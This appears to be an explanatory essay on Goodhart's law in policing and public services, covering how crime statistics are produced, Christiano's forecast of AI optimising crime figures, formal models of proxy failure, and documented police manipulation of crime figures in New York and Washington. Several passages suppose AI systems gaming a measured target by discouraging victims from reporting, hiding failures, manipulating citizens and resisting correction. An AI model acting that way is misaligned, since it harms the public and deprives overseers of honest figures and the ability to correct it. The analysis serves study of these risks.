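# Optimising for proxy measures when AI is used in policing and public services

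## How safety and public service are measured, and the worry about AI

Governments cannot directly observe how safe a city is, so they judge police forces by figures that stand in for safety, such as crimes recorded, complaints received, cases closed and money saved. They judge hospitals, child protection departments and benefits offices by similar figures. What the public wants from a service, such as fewer people harmed by crime, is the goal, which some writers call the true value. The measurable figure that officials use in its place is a proxy. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the goal, but it can stop doing so once people or machines are pushed to improve it. This tendency is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

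Many of the same bodies now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on these figures, or choose systems that are expected to improve them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worried that strong optimisation, meaning an automated search for whatever raises a number, would improve the figures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Safety and welfare would not improve, and people would find the change hard to notice or undo. How plausible this is depends partly on how the figures are produced.

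### From a burglary to a statistic

Suppose someone forces the back door of a house in Leeds and takes a laptop. The break-in is part of actual crime, which means all offences that happen, whether or not anyone reports them. No one has a list of actual crime, but there is a list of recorded crime, the offences that police enter in their records. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes in its *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) how an incident comes to be recorded.

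The police first have to hear of the burglary. The householder can report it online or by ringing 999 or 101 (the emergency and non-emergency numbers). Occasionally another agency tells the police, or officers come across the burglary on patrol. A householder who expects nothing to come of a report, or who would rather not deal with the police, may not make one, and the police may then never learn of the burglary.

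Staff at the force then decide whether a crime has taken place. Since April 2002 a national standard has required them to record any allegation that would be a crime in law, unless credible evidence to the contrary is immediately available. This raised the number of recorded crimes by adding offences that forces would previously have left out.

The force then classifies the incident using counting rules from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which set the type and number of crimes to record. If the intruder in Leeds also assaults the occupant, the force counts only the more serious crime, whereas a Scottish force would count two crimes. The force can cancel the record later if it made the entry in error or if new verifiable information shows that no crime occurred. Cancelled crimes are removed from the statistics. Forces make most cancellations before they send any data to the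 Home Office, so the published statistics show little trace of them.

Forces send the remaining records to the Home Office each month, and ONS publishes the figures each quarter after checks. ONS says the main risks to the data are that a force fails to record a crime, puts it in the wrong class, or cancels a record improperly. The force makes all of these decisions itself, and the figures measure its performance. Each force has a crime registrar with the final say on recording, and a national inspectorate examines the records. Even so, the statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation from police recorded crime in 2014 because the underlying data might not be reliable. It has since restored accreditation only for unlawful deaths, though its 2024 review found that recording had improved significantly.

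For an offence like burglary the whole route reduces to a product:

recorded crime = actual crime × reporting rate × recording rate

The reporting rate is the share of offences that victims report. The recording rate is the share of those reports that police write down as crimes of the right kind. In a hypothetical case of 1,000 burglaries, a reporting rate of 60% and a recording rate of 90% give 540 recorded burglaries. If victims lose patience and the reporting rate falls to 50%, recorded burglaries fall by a sixth, to 450, even though there were still 1,000 burglaries.

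Drug possession works the other way round. It has no victim to report it, so most of it is discovered crime, recorded because officers came across it. More patrols mean more recorded drug offences, even if people carry no more drugs. Depending on the offence, recorded crime can therefore fall while a problem remains, or rise when nothing has got worse.

Telling these possibilities apart requires an outside measure of the goal, one that the agency being judged cannot alter. The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a good example. Its interviewers ask people at home what crimes they have suffered in the past 12 months, whether or not they reported them. It drew on 31,350 interviews in the year to March 2026. Because no police officer handles the answers, changes in reporting or recording do not affect it, and ONS considers it the better guide to long-term trends for the crimes it covers. It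 excludes homicide, drug possession and crimes against businesses, as well as people living in care homes and student halls, and about half of those approached do not take part. Its local samples are also small. The survey aims for at least 585 adult interviews in most force areas, and only a few of those adults will have been burgled. Police records remain the main source of local crime figures, and a tool that forecasts crime street by street has to be trained on them.

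### What the software does

Crime prediction software uses records of where and when past offences happened to estimate where the next ones are most likely. It usually produces a map or a ranked list of small areas, which a commander can use to direct patrols. The British government wants an interactive map of this sort for England and Wales by 2030, covering theft, anti-social behaviour, knife crime and violence, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*.

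A risk score makes the same kind of estimate about a person or a case. *England and Wales*, a report from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, describes how West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to score how likely an individual is to reoffend, and how Lincolnshire Police use CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation. Elsewhere, it reports, a model predicts whether an investigation into a minor assault is likely to succeed, which depends on the police as much as on the crime.

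Tools of both kinds learn from a training label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No database records whether a person committed another offence, so the label has to be a proxy, such as an arrest, charge or conviction. A model that predicts arrests very accurately may still be a poor guide to offending, because arrests depend on where officers go as well as on what people do. If police send more officers to a street because of a forecast, those officers will make more arrests there, and those arrests enter the data for the next round of training. This is called a feedback loop, because the model's output changes the data that later trains it.

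In training by reward, by contrast, the developer sets a task and a rule for scoring attempts at it. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle often repeats a great many times. Developers train chatbots partly in this way, basing the score on people's ratings of the answers. The method is attractive because nobody has to spell out the right behaviour beforehand, but it strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour the developer never thought of.

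A reward-trained system that dealt with the public could change the number of recorded burglaries, which a burglary forecast cannot do by itself. If the system were scored on keeping that number low, discouraging a victim from reporting a burglary would improve its score as much as deterring a burglar.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano's argument starts from trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice has no such quick test, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Christiano lists several similar pairs, including raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life, and reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime.

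Christiano claims that the easier-to-measure item in each pair is already easier to pursue, and that "machine learning will widen the gap" by letting people try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. He would still be right if machine learning made police better at preventing crime, as long as it improved their ability to reduce reports even more. So a successful prevention tool does not refute the claim, and a bad one does little to confirm it. Testing the claim requires comparing how the proxy and an outside measure of the goal changed over the same period.

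The passage on policing is only two sentences long. Law enforcement, he predicts, will drive down complaints and raise people's reported sense of security. Eventually it will do this in four ways:

- creating a false sense of security
- hiding information about law enforcement's failures
- suppressing complaints
- coercing and manipulating citizens

The first is arguably a result of the other three rather than a separate method. None of the four requires a computer. Christiano argues that machine learning will amplify institutional habits that already favour measurable goals, and he remarks that none of his concerns is new. He adds the idea of search. A process that tests enough strategies by their effect on the complaint figure could arrive at suppression because it improves the figure, without any official having decided on it.

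The passage forecasts what will "eventually" happen with systems far more capable than those of 2019. The whole essay is conditional on a failure to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano offers no data and no date. He expects things to go tolerably at first, because people will notice when a proxy goes wrong, replace it with a better one, and forbid the worst abuses. In his account, the whole arrangement later grows too complicated for human reasoning to correct, so correction itself relies on trial and error against some measurable target. By then, he expects the systems to resist large-scale attempts to fix them. This is an extreme form of what others call lock-in, where a harmful system stays in use because removing it has become too costly, contested or difficult.

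This makes the forecast hard to test. A police force that adopts a bad tool, gets found out and withdraws it fits Christiano's early period, but it also fits a world where he is wrong and institutions go on catching their mistakes. Present-day evidence can still bear on the separate steps: whether police proxies stop tracking safety when there is pressure to improve them, whether software makes that worse, whether AI models trained on approval learn to mislead the people who give it, and how long correction takes.

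### Predicting, acting and falsifying

Discussions of AI and crime figures tend to run together three situations that have little in common beyond a bad number.

A system can predict a poor proxy without acting to change it. For example, a model that scores people's risk of reoffending may learn from arrest records. Two people who behave identically may then get different scores because one lives on a heavily patrolled street. The fault lies in using arrests as the label for reoffending, and in officials who read a forecast of arrests as a forecast of crime.

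A system can also act to improve a proxy, as in Christiano's forecast. The government is paying for AI to triage calls to 101, because 60% of them concern matters for some other organisation, according to the crime and policing minister, Sarah Jones, in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*. If a developer trained such a system by reward and scored it on the share of calls that end without a crime report, it could score well by passing a complaint about missed bins to the council, or by wearing down a burglary victim with questions until she hung up. This scoring rule is hypothetical, and the real project's stated aim is to get each call to the right agency.

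Finally, people can falsify a proxy. An officer can improve the burglary figures without any software by recording a burglary as criminal damage. AI may make this quicker, but the officer still chooses the aim. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, an officer had uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked for a victim's statement written "to achieve the highest sentence". *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the statement did draw on what the victim had said, so this was closer to inflating a record than to inventing one. The officer chose a measurable result, the length of the sentence, and used Copilot to try to increase it, though Copilot had not been trained for that purpose.

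Each situation also needs a different fix. A better label helps with a poor prediction but doesn't address a dishonest officer. Audits of paper records may catch the officer but could miss a system that discourages victims before any record exists.

### How far AI has spread by late 2026

The government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, on 10 June 2026. It has £75 million over three years, within a £140 million programme, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Its early work includes pilots, in up to ten forces, of tools that sort and summarise digital evidence. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports that a mapping project led by the university found 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system, of which 27 were live and around 34 on trial. Most of this is clerical or investigative work,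 far from an autonomous system instructed to reduce crime figures. Some of it, however, does involve how offences become crime statistics. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists classifying crimes among the tasks AI could take over, and includes "crime data integrity tools" in PoliceAI's first-year priorities. Such tools could raise or lower the recording rate, depending on what their builders reward.

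Jones has set a target of freeing at least 6 million hours of police time by the end of 2028. Hours freed are a proxy, and they are easier to measure than what officers do with the time. Similar figures are used outside policing, and Jones also said that AI saves asylum decision makers over an hour per case. But in October PoliceAI's head, Alex Murray, told forces to pause some uses of generative AI (software that produces new text or images), including preparing court statements, according to the computing lecturer Simon Thorne in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*.

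The American picture is patchier because policing there is split among thousands of separate agencies. At a National Policing Institute roundtable in April 2026, 83% of the agencies present had formally deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had given no AI-specific training, according to Police1's *Why police agencies need an AI adoption strategy, not just AI tools*. Only a little more than a dozen agencies took part, and agencies that attend a meeting about AI are probably keener on it than most. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the company Flock has about 120,000 licence plate readers and cameras across the country, and that officers can search for vehicles by their features or, on full video cameras, describe what they want to find in their own words. Departments are also buying software that drafts police reports. Watford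 (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes one such product, Mark43's ReportAI, which uses a transcript of an officer's body-camera footage.

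## Theory: when improving a measure stops improving the thing measured

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it as a means of control. The line later appeared in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of his own account, he meant it as a joke and based it on a few observations, without deeper analysis. Goodhart adds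 that an authority with a target wants to claim success, and may be reluctant to act when it notices someone manipulating the figures. A minister who has promised to reduce crime has a similar motive not to ask how the crime figures fell.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same view by studying social programmes, and in 1976 he stated it as a pair of laws. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to track. One example was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Campbell reported that some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which distorted both the clearance rate and the sentencing. He also thought the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on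 crime had been to corrupt the crime figures, though he admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), a study of political pressure and crime reporting in Washington, suggests why such pressure falls on the police. A government can reduce poverty and racism only slowly, so anyone who wants quick results has to rely on police and courts.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

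Neither law explains how a measure diverges from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise in the measure. Suppose a police chief ranks 40 districts by how far recorded burglary has fallen and praises the top one. That district is probably well run, but it was probably also lucky, because picking the highest score favours districts whose scores were raised by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, rates it the easiest mechanism to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

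In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Among forces with typical numbers of complaints, fewer complaints might well indicate better conduct. But a force with no complaints probably has a complaints system that nobody can use, and data from ordinary forces would not show this. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal mechanism as harder to foresee than noise, because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

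The causal mechanism appears when someone acts on the measure. In a benefits office, staff who know the rules well may close cases quickly and make few mistakes, so speed is a fair sign of quality. Ordering everyone to work faster doesn't teach them the rules. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the action falls on an intermediate step between goal and measure. For example, if a burglary enters police records through the victim's call, reducing the number of calls will lower recorded burglary without affecting burglary itself.

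The adversarial mechanism involves another party with different aims. A fraud ring that learns which risk score triggers an investigation can keep its benefit claims just below that score. Sometimes the authority creates the conflict by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the rewarded party finds and changes some cause of the measure that the authority had ignored because it was unobserved or had always been constant.

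Reporting rates could easily be a cause of this kind. While nobody is trying to change it, the share of burglary victims who call the police may stay fairly steady, and recorded burglary is then a decent guide to actual burglary. A system rewarded for low recorded burglary has an incentive to lower that share, which everyone else took as fixed. Christiano's forecast is a cobra effect in this sense, and it also depends on how capable the system is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how language models fare when optimised against a learned score. It set the adversarial mechanism aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the score, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

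*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification, arguing that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one, because Goodhart was talking about pressure applied for control, and a district can top a league table by luck without any such pressure. A study showing that a risk score is noisy therefore does little to support Christiano's worry, which is about systems that act.

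### Recorded burglary as a worked example

Take the earlier case of 1,000 burglaries, with a reporting rate of 0.5 and a recording rate of 0.9, and suppose they all happen in one city in a year. Recorded burglary is then

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 450

The city sets up an automated system to lower this number and gives it two options. It can fund better locks, which would prevent 5% of burglaries, or lengthen the online reporting form, which would prevent none but would cut the reporting rate from 0.5 to 0.42. The table shows the results of each option, and of lengthening the form while burglary rises by 10%. The last column assumes a victim survey that counts every burglary.

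| Option | Actual burglaries | Reporting rate | Recorded burglaries | Burglaries in a perfect survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0.50 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Better locks | 950 | 0.50 | 427.5 | 950 |
| Longer form | 1,000 | 0.42 | 378 | 1,000 |
| Longer form, burglary up 10% | 1,100 | 0.42 | 415.8 | 1,100 |

A search that ranks the options by recorded burglary will choose the longer form, even if the form makes actual burglaries rise by 10%. It would choose the locks only if actual burglaries rose above about 1,130.

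This is because the three factors multiply. A 1% cut in any of them lowers the figure by 1%, so the figure alone gives no reason to prefer less burglary to less reporting. The longer form cuts the reporting rate from 50% to 42%, a fall of 16%. To match that, prevention would have to cut burglaries by 16%, to 840, which is much harder than adding pages to a form. Misclassifying enough burglaries as criminal damage to lower the recording rate to 0.756 would also bring the figure to 378.

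Using the survey alone reverses the choice, because surveyed burglaries are 950 with the locks and 1,000 with the form. If the city adds recorded and surveyed burglaries together, the locks are better by only half a burglary, at 1,377.5 against 1,378. If it averages the percentage falls in the two measures, the form is better again, with an average of 8% (from 16% and 0%) against 5% for the locks. The survey is more useful as a check. The ratio of recorded to surveyed burglaries is 0.45 with or without the locks but 0.378 with the longer form, so a rule against any option that lowers this ratio would exclude the form before anyone compared scores.

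Real surveys can be too small to detect modest changes in crime. The Crime Survey aims for a sample of at least 585 people in most force areas. If 2% of adults suffer a burglary each year, a sample of 585 would contain about 12 victims, and a 5% fall would reduce that number by less than one. The national sample of 31,350 would contain about 627 victims, give or take 25 from sampling alone, so one year's results could not reliably reveal a 5% fall nationally either. People can also try to influence survey results. Campbell expected that once governments used surveys to judge local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers, much as they campaign for votes.

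### What a good score is worth

The burglary example has no noise in it. Most of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law starts from a noisy measure, with

proxy = goal + error

Recorded crime also fits this form, because taking logarithms turns its three factors into a sum. We assume that higher values are better and measure everything from its average. We also assume that the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), with variances σ²goal and σ²error. If a district has a proxy score of u, how well has it really done?

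To find out, split the goal into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder:

goal = k × proxy + remainder

Choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. This requires k to equal the covariance of the goal and the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. The covariance is σ²goal, because the independent error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of the proxy is σ²goal + σ²error. For normal variables like these, no correlation also means independence, so the proxy carries no information about the remainder, which averages zero. Therefore

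E[goal | proxy = u] = u × σ²goal / (σ²goal + σ²error)

where the left-hand side means the expected value of the goal given a proxy score of u.

Suppose real changes in burglary vary between districts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and errors in the recorded changes have a standard deviation of 4. Real changes then account for 9/25, or 0.36, of the variance in recorded changes. A district whose recorded fall beats the average by 10 points has probably done about 3.6 points better than average, and one that is 20 points ahead has probably done about 7.2 points better. The gap between the recorded and real advantage doubles from 6.4 to 12.8 points, but the higher score still points to the better district. Under these assumptions, picking the top scorer does no harm, though the real improvement is likely to be smaller than the score suggests.

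The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to be related. With a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, the fraction becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is the earlier formula when c is zero. Their result covers goals that vary more than the error does, and for those the fraction is always positive. In crime figures the error may well vary more than the goal, but the same fraction applies if the variables are normally distributed. In the district example, a is 9 and b is 16. If c is −10, the fraction is −0.2, so a district that scores 10 points above average has probably done 2 points worse than average. A covariance like that could arise if victims gave up reporting in districts where burglary was getting worse.

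Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, among the very highest scores, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero even while the expected value of the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. For example, the top ten districts in a long league table might all be good, but their order within the ten would have almost no relation to how good each one is.

### Rare, enormous errors

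Very large errors are almost impossible when errors follow a bell curve, but they occasionally occur when the distribution is heavy-tailed. Choosing the best score out of many tends to select them.

Suppose burglary in a district seldom falls by more than 15% in a year, but one district in 200 has a computer fault that loses half its burglary reports. Among 10 districts, there is about a 5% chance that any has the fault, so the largest recorded fall is probably at least partly real. Among 1,000 districts, the chance is over 99%, and the largest recorded fall almost certainly comes from a district with the fault. If faults strike at random, the expected change in burglary in that district is just the average for all districts, so picking the district with the largest recorded fall gives a worse choice from 1,000 districts than from 10.

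Every fault in this example is the same size. Theorists usually study power laws, under which errors of any size are possible and larger ones become rarer only gradually. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares normally distributed errors with power-law errors and finds that Goodhart's law is very weak when errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

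Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which more optimisation drives the goal all the way to its minimum. The goal has a light tail and cannot fall below zero, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is small. Among cases that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b here describes the tail of the error and a larger b means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. The thinner tail does more damage because an enormous error can then occur only if the goal is extremely close to zero. A thinner tail is therefore no protection if errors grow as the service gets worse, as they would if people stopped complaining to a police force they had given up on.

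Researchers don't yet know how often real measures behave this way. Majka and El-Mhamdi built their example by hand, and they call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot tell in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, so there should be a limit on how far they push it, and that harm is plausibly the default outcome. Their case for a limit is the stronger of the two, because not knowing how the errors are distributed is a reason for caution but doesn't make the worst distribution likely. People also know roughly where errors in crime figures come from, such as discouraged victims, lost reports and misclassified offences, and an auditor can check for each.

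### Rewarding one task and omitting others

The problems described so far come from inaccurate measures, but even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm when it covers only part of the job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who has several tasks, some of them hard for the employer to measure. A strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. The employer may therefore do better with weak incentives, or a fixed wage, even when it has a good objective measure of one task and its staff respond eagerly to bonuses. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* illustrates the point with teachers whose pay depends on test scores.

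In a police version, an officer divides 40 hours a week between investigating burglaries, which the force counts, and visiting victims, which it doesn't. Suppose the public value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first few hours do the most good. An even split is worth 2 × √20, or about 8.9. If, apart from pay, the officer cares only about total hours, even a tiny bonus for investigations is enough to move all 40 hours to them. Investigative output then rises by 41%, but total public value falls to √40, or about 6.3, even though the officer works as hard as before.

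Weak incentives work on people because most employees will do some useful work that nobody rewards. A system trained purely by reward may have no such tendency. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation with a robot whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that people value. The features compete for limited resources. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in its objective, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

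A hypothetical police service produces four things of equal value: solved crimes, fast responses, fair treatment and help for victims. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The service starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total value of 16. A system rewarded only for solved crimes and fast responses might first bring all four to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. But its own score can still rise, so it continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The system's own score rises throughout, and an evaluator who arrived halfway through would have called it a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall for software that recommends online content.

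Their second theorem states when the loss has no limit. Whatever level of welfare someone names, optimising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push welfare below it, given these assumptions:

- more of every feature is better, but a shared limit on resources means that none can keep growing unless another shrinks
- moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of possible states above any given level of welfare is compact)
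- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do that much damage
- the robot keeps going until its score is as high as it can get

The police example avoids unlimited loss because nothing in it can fall below zero. In real services, courts, inspectors and journalists also limit how badly a force can treat victims, but only if they hear about it, which is one reason hiding failures is such a serious item on Christiano's list. The last assumption is also far from current practice, since police software optimises within a narrow task and then stops.

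Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work within their model. One is to prevent the robot from changing any omitted feature, so that every gain in its score is a real gain, but this requires someone to know all the omitted features. The other is to keep revising the objective, so that at each interval the robot works on whatever people currently value most for the resources it uses. Welfare improves as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and leaves people free to revise. If the robot might waste resources, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case outcome. Revising the objective is much like the patching that Christiano expects to work at first, until a later period when people can no longer do it in time.

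### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Optimising a measure less aggressively helps to avoid selecting errors. Suppose about five of 1,000 districts have faulty databases. A chief who copies the district with the largest recorded fall will almost certainly copy one of these. If she instead picks at random from the 100 best-looking districts, the risk drops to about 5%, because only about five of them have faults. This approach, which AI researchers call quantilisation, gives up some of the possible gain to lower the risk of choosing a freak result.

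*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "accidental steering", in which several agents each push a system by an amount that is harmless on its own, but together push it past the point where their measures still work. Suppose a call-handling tool, an online form and a crime-classification tool each lose 5% of the burglaries that reach them. Recorded burglary falls from 450 to 386, about 14%, although no supplier is responsible for more than a 5% loss.

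Limiting the actions available to a system is another protection. Software that can only suggest patrol routes cannot lengthen a form, though it can still mislead in other ways. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that crime prediction software typically aims to predict where crime is most likely, which is only a proxy for the software's stated purpose. Manheim adds that a feedback loop can make a wrong prediction look right, and other researchers have modelled such loops with balls drawn from an urn.

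The proxy's errors also need to be light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are very rare, and unrelated to how serious the real problem is. Nobody can verify this from the proxy alone, but an agency can inspect its best results before it rewards or copies them. If the biggest improvements are repeatedly found to be data faults, selecting harder for improvement on the proxy will only find more faults.

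The most important condition is that whatever is being optimised cannot influence the measurement itself. The burglary example had only two options and no random error, but the search still chose the longer form because the form could change how many victims reported. A patrol map has little effect on burglary reports but a large effect on recorded drug possession. A system that answers calls or classifies crimes affects the figures as part of its normal work, so recorded crime is a bad way to score it, however mild the optimisation. A better score would come from a separate body that phoned a random sample of callers, including those whose calls never became crime reports, and asked whether they had got the help they needed.

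## Surveys, testimony and audits of police crime figures

Police commanders have long been judged on recorded crime, much like an AI system that answers calls and is scored on the same figure. Their response, which involved no AI, gives some idea of how easily that figure can improve without progress towards the goal.

### CompStat in New York

In 1994 the New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, a management system based on crime figures. At weekly meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their latest numbers and what they were doing about any increase. Commanders whose numbers stayed bad could lose their posts. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) lists the system's principles as accurate and timely intelligence, rapid deployment, effective tactics,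 and follow-up to hold commanders accountable. The first and last of these principles conflict, because a commander who is accountable for the figures also supervises the people who write the crime reports.

In 2008 John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the political scientist Eli Silverman posted a questionnaire about crime reporting to 1,197 retired officers who had reached the rank of captain or higher. They got 491 replies (41%), 323 of them from people who had retired in 1995 or later. Their book *The Crime Numbers Game* (2012) reports that officers who had worked under CompStat described much stronger pressure to lower the main crime figures than those who had left before it. More than 100 knew of changes to crime reports that they considered unethical. Retired officers said that some officers searched eBay for a lower price for a stolen item, because stealing goods worth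 more than $1,000 was a felony that counted in the main figures. They also said that some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of complaining.

Retirees might have known of such changes only from gossip, so a second survey, in 2012, asked about personal knowledge. Eterno and Silverman emailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks, and 1,962 (48%) answered. About half of the respondents who had retired since 2002 said they had personal knowledge of manipulated crime reports. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (2016), by Eterno, Verma and Silverman in *Justice Quarterly*, analysed 1,770 of the responses and concluded that management pressure and misuse of the performance system were key explanations for the manipulation.

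That conclusion depends on the same people describing both the pressure and the manipulation, and an officer who left on bad terms might well exaggerate both. Most of the retirees contacted didn't reply, and those with a grievance probably had more reason to respond. Nobody can check an anonymous recollection against a particular crime report. It is also hard to estimate how many crimes were affected from the number of officers who knew of manipulation. If a sergeant altered five burglary reports in front of 20 officers, all 20 could truthfully say they knew about it. The surveys are decent evidence that many officers knew of manipulation, but they can't measure how much it changed the figures.

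Some corroborating evidence doesn't rely on memory. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded his superiors pressuring officers over crime reports. In 2012 the department admitted in an internal report that at least one precinct had systematically under-reported crime, according to the Washington Free Beacon. A review ordered by the police commissioner concluded in 2013 that misclassification might have an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates. The Free Beacon also reports, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, that police in Los Angeles misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which lowered the city's violent crime rate by 7%.

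A 7% error is far too small to explain the fall in New York's recorded crime. Between 1990 and 2009 the recorded rates of homicide, robbery and burglary each fell by more than 80%, and car theft fell by more than 90%. In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared these figures with records that the police did not control. Health officials count homicides separately, and their totals closely matched the police totals. Insurance claims for stolen cars fell about as steeply as recorded car theft. To produce the recorded fall in robbery by falsification alone, the police would have had to hide more than four in five robberies by 2009.

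Assault and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) fell by less, roughly two-thirds. These are among the easiest offences to downgrade, since an officer can record a lower value for the stolen goods or a less serious injury. If downgrading had been the main cause of the recorded fall in crime, they should have fallen the most. Zimring's evidence is strongest for homicide and car theft, so there could still have been a good deal of manipulation in the figures for other offences. His evidence also doesn't show that CompStat made the city safer, because crime had started falling before 1994.

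### Offences that left the daily count in Washington

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002. It publishes a daily crime report covering nine types of serious offence. An officer can lower those figures without destroying any records by classifying an offence under a category outside the nine.

By 2019, some officers were recording thefts and shoplifting as "taking property without right", a category that the daily report leaves out. According to court records cited by the Washington Free Beacon, a police official asked a captain in April 2018 for "a solution for the theft problem", which was pushing up his district's statistics, and the solution was to reclassify the thefts in this way. In March 2019 another captain emailed his officers, asking them to do the same for minor thefts. An officer named Djossou reported the practice to internal affairs,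 which opened an investigation that year.

The matter became a national dispute in 2025. In May the department suspended Michael Pulliam, commander of the Third District, over allegations that he had altered crime reports, which he denies. In August President Trump declared a crime emergency, sent in the National Guard and accused the city of publishing "Fake Crime numbers". Republicans in Congress and federal prosecutors then opened investigations. By then both parties had a political interest in how the figures were interpreted.

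The House Oversight Committee's Republican majority published its findings in December in *Leadership Breakdown* (2025). Its staff had interviewed the seven serving district commanders and one who was suspended. The report alleges that the police chief, Pamela Smith, cared more about lowering the public figures than about lowering crime, and that she humiliated or transferred people who brought her bad numbers. Commanders had to attend five crime briefings a week, two in person and three by video. One of them, called to the front over a spree of about 13 robberies, recalled thinking "I swear I did not commit them". Smith has denied authorising or supporting any manipulation.

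The majority's most specific evidence concerns how offences were classified. Commanders said Smith required them to tell their superiors about certain crimes before classifying the offences. Commander A (the committee withheld the names) described reporting a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior phoned an executive assistant chief and reported back that it was "endangerment with a firearm", a recently created offence that the daily report omits. Commander B described reports in which someone came home to find the door open and a television missing, and officers recorded an unlawful entry and a theft instead of a burglary.

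| Offence in the daily report | What officers allegedly recorded instead | Where the allegation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | Endangerment with a firearm | Commander A, in the majority report |
| Burglary | Unlawful entry and theft | Commander B, in the majority report |
| Theft | Taking property without right | Court records and the police internal investigation |

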